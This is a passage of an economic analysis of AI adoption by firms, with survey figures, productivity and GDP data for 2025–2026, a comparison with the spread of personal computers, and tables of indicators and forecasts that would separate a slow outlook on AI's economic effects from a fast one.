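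How much firms use AI matters more than any of these shares. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Of the small firms using AI that Goldman Sachs surveyed, 18 percent said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

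Firms with AI agents also restrict what the agents can do. PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown 'Zero' Payoff Outside Tech* (2026) cites a survey in which 89 percent of executives used agents in at least one part of the business. But 78 percent would let agents only read company systems, 18 percent would let them act with a person's approval, and 2 percent would let them do routine work on their own. This is the most direct evidence that permission is a bottleneck. It doesn't show whether the executives are too cautious or the agents too unreliable. If agents make far fewer mistakes in 2028 and the 2 percent has hardly risen, caution will be the better explanation.

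### Why use, revenue and productivity diverge

By a rough calculation, if 41 percent of workers use AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and it saves them a third of that time, total output rises by about 0.5 percent. Executives give a similar estimate in an October 2026 revision of *Firm Data on AI*, which covers nearly 9,000 of them in seven countries. They say AI has added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years, or 0.6 percent in total, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). Low use is therefore enough to explain the small effect on productivity, but the reasons people use AI so little still need explaining.

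AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI model makers already account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put the company's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Together, these revenues equal about 0.4 percent of American GDP, although many of the two companies' customers are abroad.

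Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than what they gain. A company may spend heavily on experiments that save it nothing, while a lawyer with a $20 subscription may save ten hours a month. Prices also fall, so AI companies' revenue could level off while use keeps growing. Ramp found that among some of its customers, the amount of text that AI processed grew faster than spending on it between mid-September and mid-October 2026, according to Exame's *IA ainda não mostra ganhos claros fora das gigantes, diz consultoria* (2026).

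Buyers' profits have changed much less than sellers' revenue. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same McKinsey survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of all respondents reported any effect on earnings, the same as in 2025, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026). McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, and people who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than most.

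Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, goes further and says AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI* (2026), his evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index. But the 493 also include technology companies, as Exame points out, and revenue per worker isn't the same as output per hour.

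Margins can also stay flat when AI brings large gains. If ten rival insurers use AI to handle claims for $5 less per customer, competition may force each to cut its price by $5. Their profit per customer then stays the same and their revenue falls, although they do the same work with fewer people. Customers get the benefit, which should show up in productivity statistics even though it doesn't in company accounts.

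### Productivity and growth in late 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary too much to be a good guide. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave an even higher rate, 4.9 percent, for the third quarter of 2025, when productivity was up only 1.9 percent from a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026 it was up 2.1 percent from a year earlier. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3 percent.

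Productivity grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022, according to San Francisco Fed calculations reported by Exame. The Fed leaves open how much of the faster growth is due to AI. If executives are right that AI added 0.2 points, it explains about a fifth of the increase.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause of the productivity acceleration. Revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) show that productivity grew faster in 2024 (3.2 percent), when fewer firms had AI, than in 2025 (2.3 percent). Carollo and colleagues likewise think the acceleration probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI has had small and mixed effects on jobs so far.

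On 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, the fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8 percent. The productivity figure came out before this revision, so it will probably rise too.

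But GDP counts a data centre as output when builders finish it, even if nobody finds a good use for the AI inside. Fast growth in 2026 therefore comes partly from spending on AI rather than from using it. The first estimate for the quarter showed business investment growing at 12.7 percent and spending on computers and similar equipment at 37.4 percent, while housing investment fell, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). If business investment kept growing at 12.7 percent and GDP at 3.4 percent, business investment's share of GDP would double in about eight years. The fast view can be right only if something like this happens, because an economy can't rebuild its factories quickly without investing much more of what it produces.

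Growth by industry only partly fits the expected order. In the second quarter, the information industry contributed 0.52 percentage points to GDP growth and finance 0.50, compared with 0.14 for construction and 0.13 for utilities, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). Transport and warehousing subtracted 0.37. But durable-goods makers also contributed 0.50, perhaps helped by data-centre orders, and property contributed the most, at 0.57.

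Economists could detect fast change in the productivity statistics much sooner than slow change. Suppose annual productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 points around its trend. The average over n years then has a typical error of 1.5/√n points, and economists can distinguish a change in the trend from normal variation once it is about twice that error. They would need about nine years of data to be confident that AI had added one point to annual growth, but only one year if it had added four points.

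### What would count against each side

The table applies to the United States three to five years after AI can do most cognitive work. The thresholds are rough judgements. The growth thresholds take account of Jones and Tonetti's fast and slow simulations.

| Indicator | Slow view expects | Fast view expects | Latest reading | Counts against the slow view | Counts against the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
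| Firms' use of AI | Wide use, but few agents act alone | Agents do whole jobs in most industries | 25% of firms use AI, and 2% of executives would let agents work alone | Most large firms let agents work alone | Fewer than one in ten do |
| Profits from AI | Mostly at AI companies and a few leading users | At most firms, until competition lowers prices | 37% of McKinsey's respondents report any effect | Over 70%, including hospitals and builders | Still about 40%, with no fall in prices |
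| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 to 3% a year | Over 4% and rising | 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 4% for three years | Under 3% throughout |
| Private investment | Under 20% of GDP | Over 25% of GDP | About 18% | Over 25%, well beyond data centres | Under 20% |
| Retiring a large old system | Several years | Under a year | US agencies replaced 3 of their 10 worst in about six years | Typically under a year | Typically over three years |
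| Wait for a large transformer | Over two years whenever demand is high | Under a year once new factories open | 2 to 4 years | Under a year while output doubles | Over two years |
| GDP growth | 2 to 3% a year | Over 6% and rising | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 | Over 5% for three years | Under 3% throughout |

Some of these indicators could be misleading. Waits for electrical transformers would also shrink if the AI boom collapsed, so a short wait is evidence against the view that AI's economic effects will be slow only if factories are making many more transformers. Productivity growth of 3.5 percent would be consistent with both views. Most of these indicators also change late, because factories and old payment systems are among the last things AI would change.

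AI research could provide an earlier sign. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Each one-point improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of what models can do, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The current figure is around 9 percent and seems to be rising, but the calculation is very uncertain because it depends on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them. According to the paper, AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other valuable work. If the figure passed 15 percent and growth outside software stayed ordinary for five years, that would be strong evidence for the slow view.

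### How long computers took

Goldman Sachs has compared AI with the personal computer. Its economist Elsie Peng studied how investment in computers and communications affected productivity in different industries. She found a slight loss for four years, statistically significant gains only after eight, and a peak gain of about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. The productivity boom took about 15 years to appear in national figures, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the IBM PC's release in 1981, significant gains would arrive around 2030, peak around 2034 and appear in national figures around 2037.

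Peng's explanation is mostly the same reorganisation that produces the productivity J-curve. Goldman estimates that each dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data and new ways of working. An Atlanta Fed survey implies that firms will spend about $280 billion on these for AI in 2026. At the old ratio, that would match only $165 billion of hardware, less than a quarter of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest. But the old ratio may not apply, because thousands of firms can share one data centre and much of the new hardware trains future models instead of serving customers.

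The 15 years also include time when the technology wasn't ready. Chips and telephone equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, and hardly any firm could use the internet. Firms increased their spending on reorganisation only in the mid-1990s, and the boom followed within a few years. Factories' productivity had similarly surged soon after electric power became cheap. Peng's dates are a reasonable forecast if the chatbots of 2022 were already the capable AI in the claim. If that AI arrives in, say, 2028, her comparison doesn't show whether firms will need another 15 years or only a few.

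Lichtenberg thinks workers may make the wait longer than Goldman expects. He cites a survey in which 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and another in which over 54 percent had avoided their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. He warns that the firms behind the first survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption. People also avoid tools that don't work well, so the second figure may reflect poor tools as much as resistance.

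### Forecasts that can be scored

Most AI forecasts that have come due were about what AI can do, and they have been wrong in both directions. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. By contrast, the AI Futures Project overestimated the speed of progress in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses people at AI research within about two years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, changes it expected in two years would take about three.

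Neither result tests the claim about diffusion, and a scenario that runs a year late is still very fast.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median for full automation had been 2164. The question about full automation asked when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, not when employers would use them, though Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap is better evidence of how people answer such questions than of friction in adopting AI.

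Firms' short-term forecasts of their own AI use have been much more accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of American firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June use was in line with that, according to Allen. The following winter, firms' answers implied that 22 percent would use it six months later, and in late July 21.8 percent did. In the spring, between 20 and 23 percent expected to use it within six months, and by early November 25 percent did, slightly more than expected.

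The next table lists forecasts about diffusion that are still open. The one about work hours comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts.

| Forecast | Due | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years | About 2029 | About 0.2 points a year over the past three years |
| AI will assist with 18% of American work hours | 2030 | About 4% in late 2024 |
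| In OECD countries, about 45% of all firms and over 80% of large ones will use AI | 2030 | 20.3% and 52.1% in 2025 |
| Goldman Sachs's comparison implies gains of up to 0.6 points a year | 2030 to 2034 | Too small to measure |

All four forecasts fit the slow view. The executives forecast productivity gains of less than half a percentage point a year, yet they expect AI to cut jobs, while their employees expect it to create them. If capable AI arrives by 2028, firms' productivity gains would have to be several times larger than forecast for the fast view to be right. The OECD's forecast may be the first to prove too low, because it implies that AI use will rise by about five percentage points a year, and use among American firms has been rising by eight.
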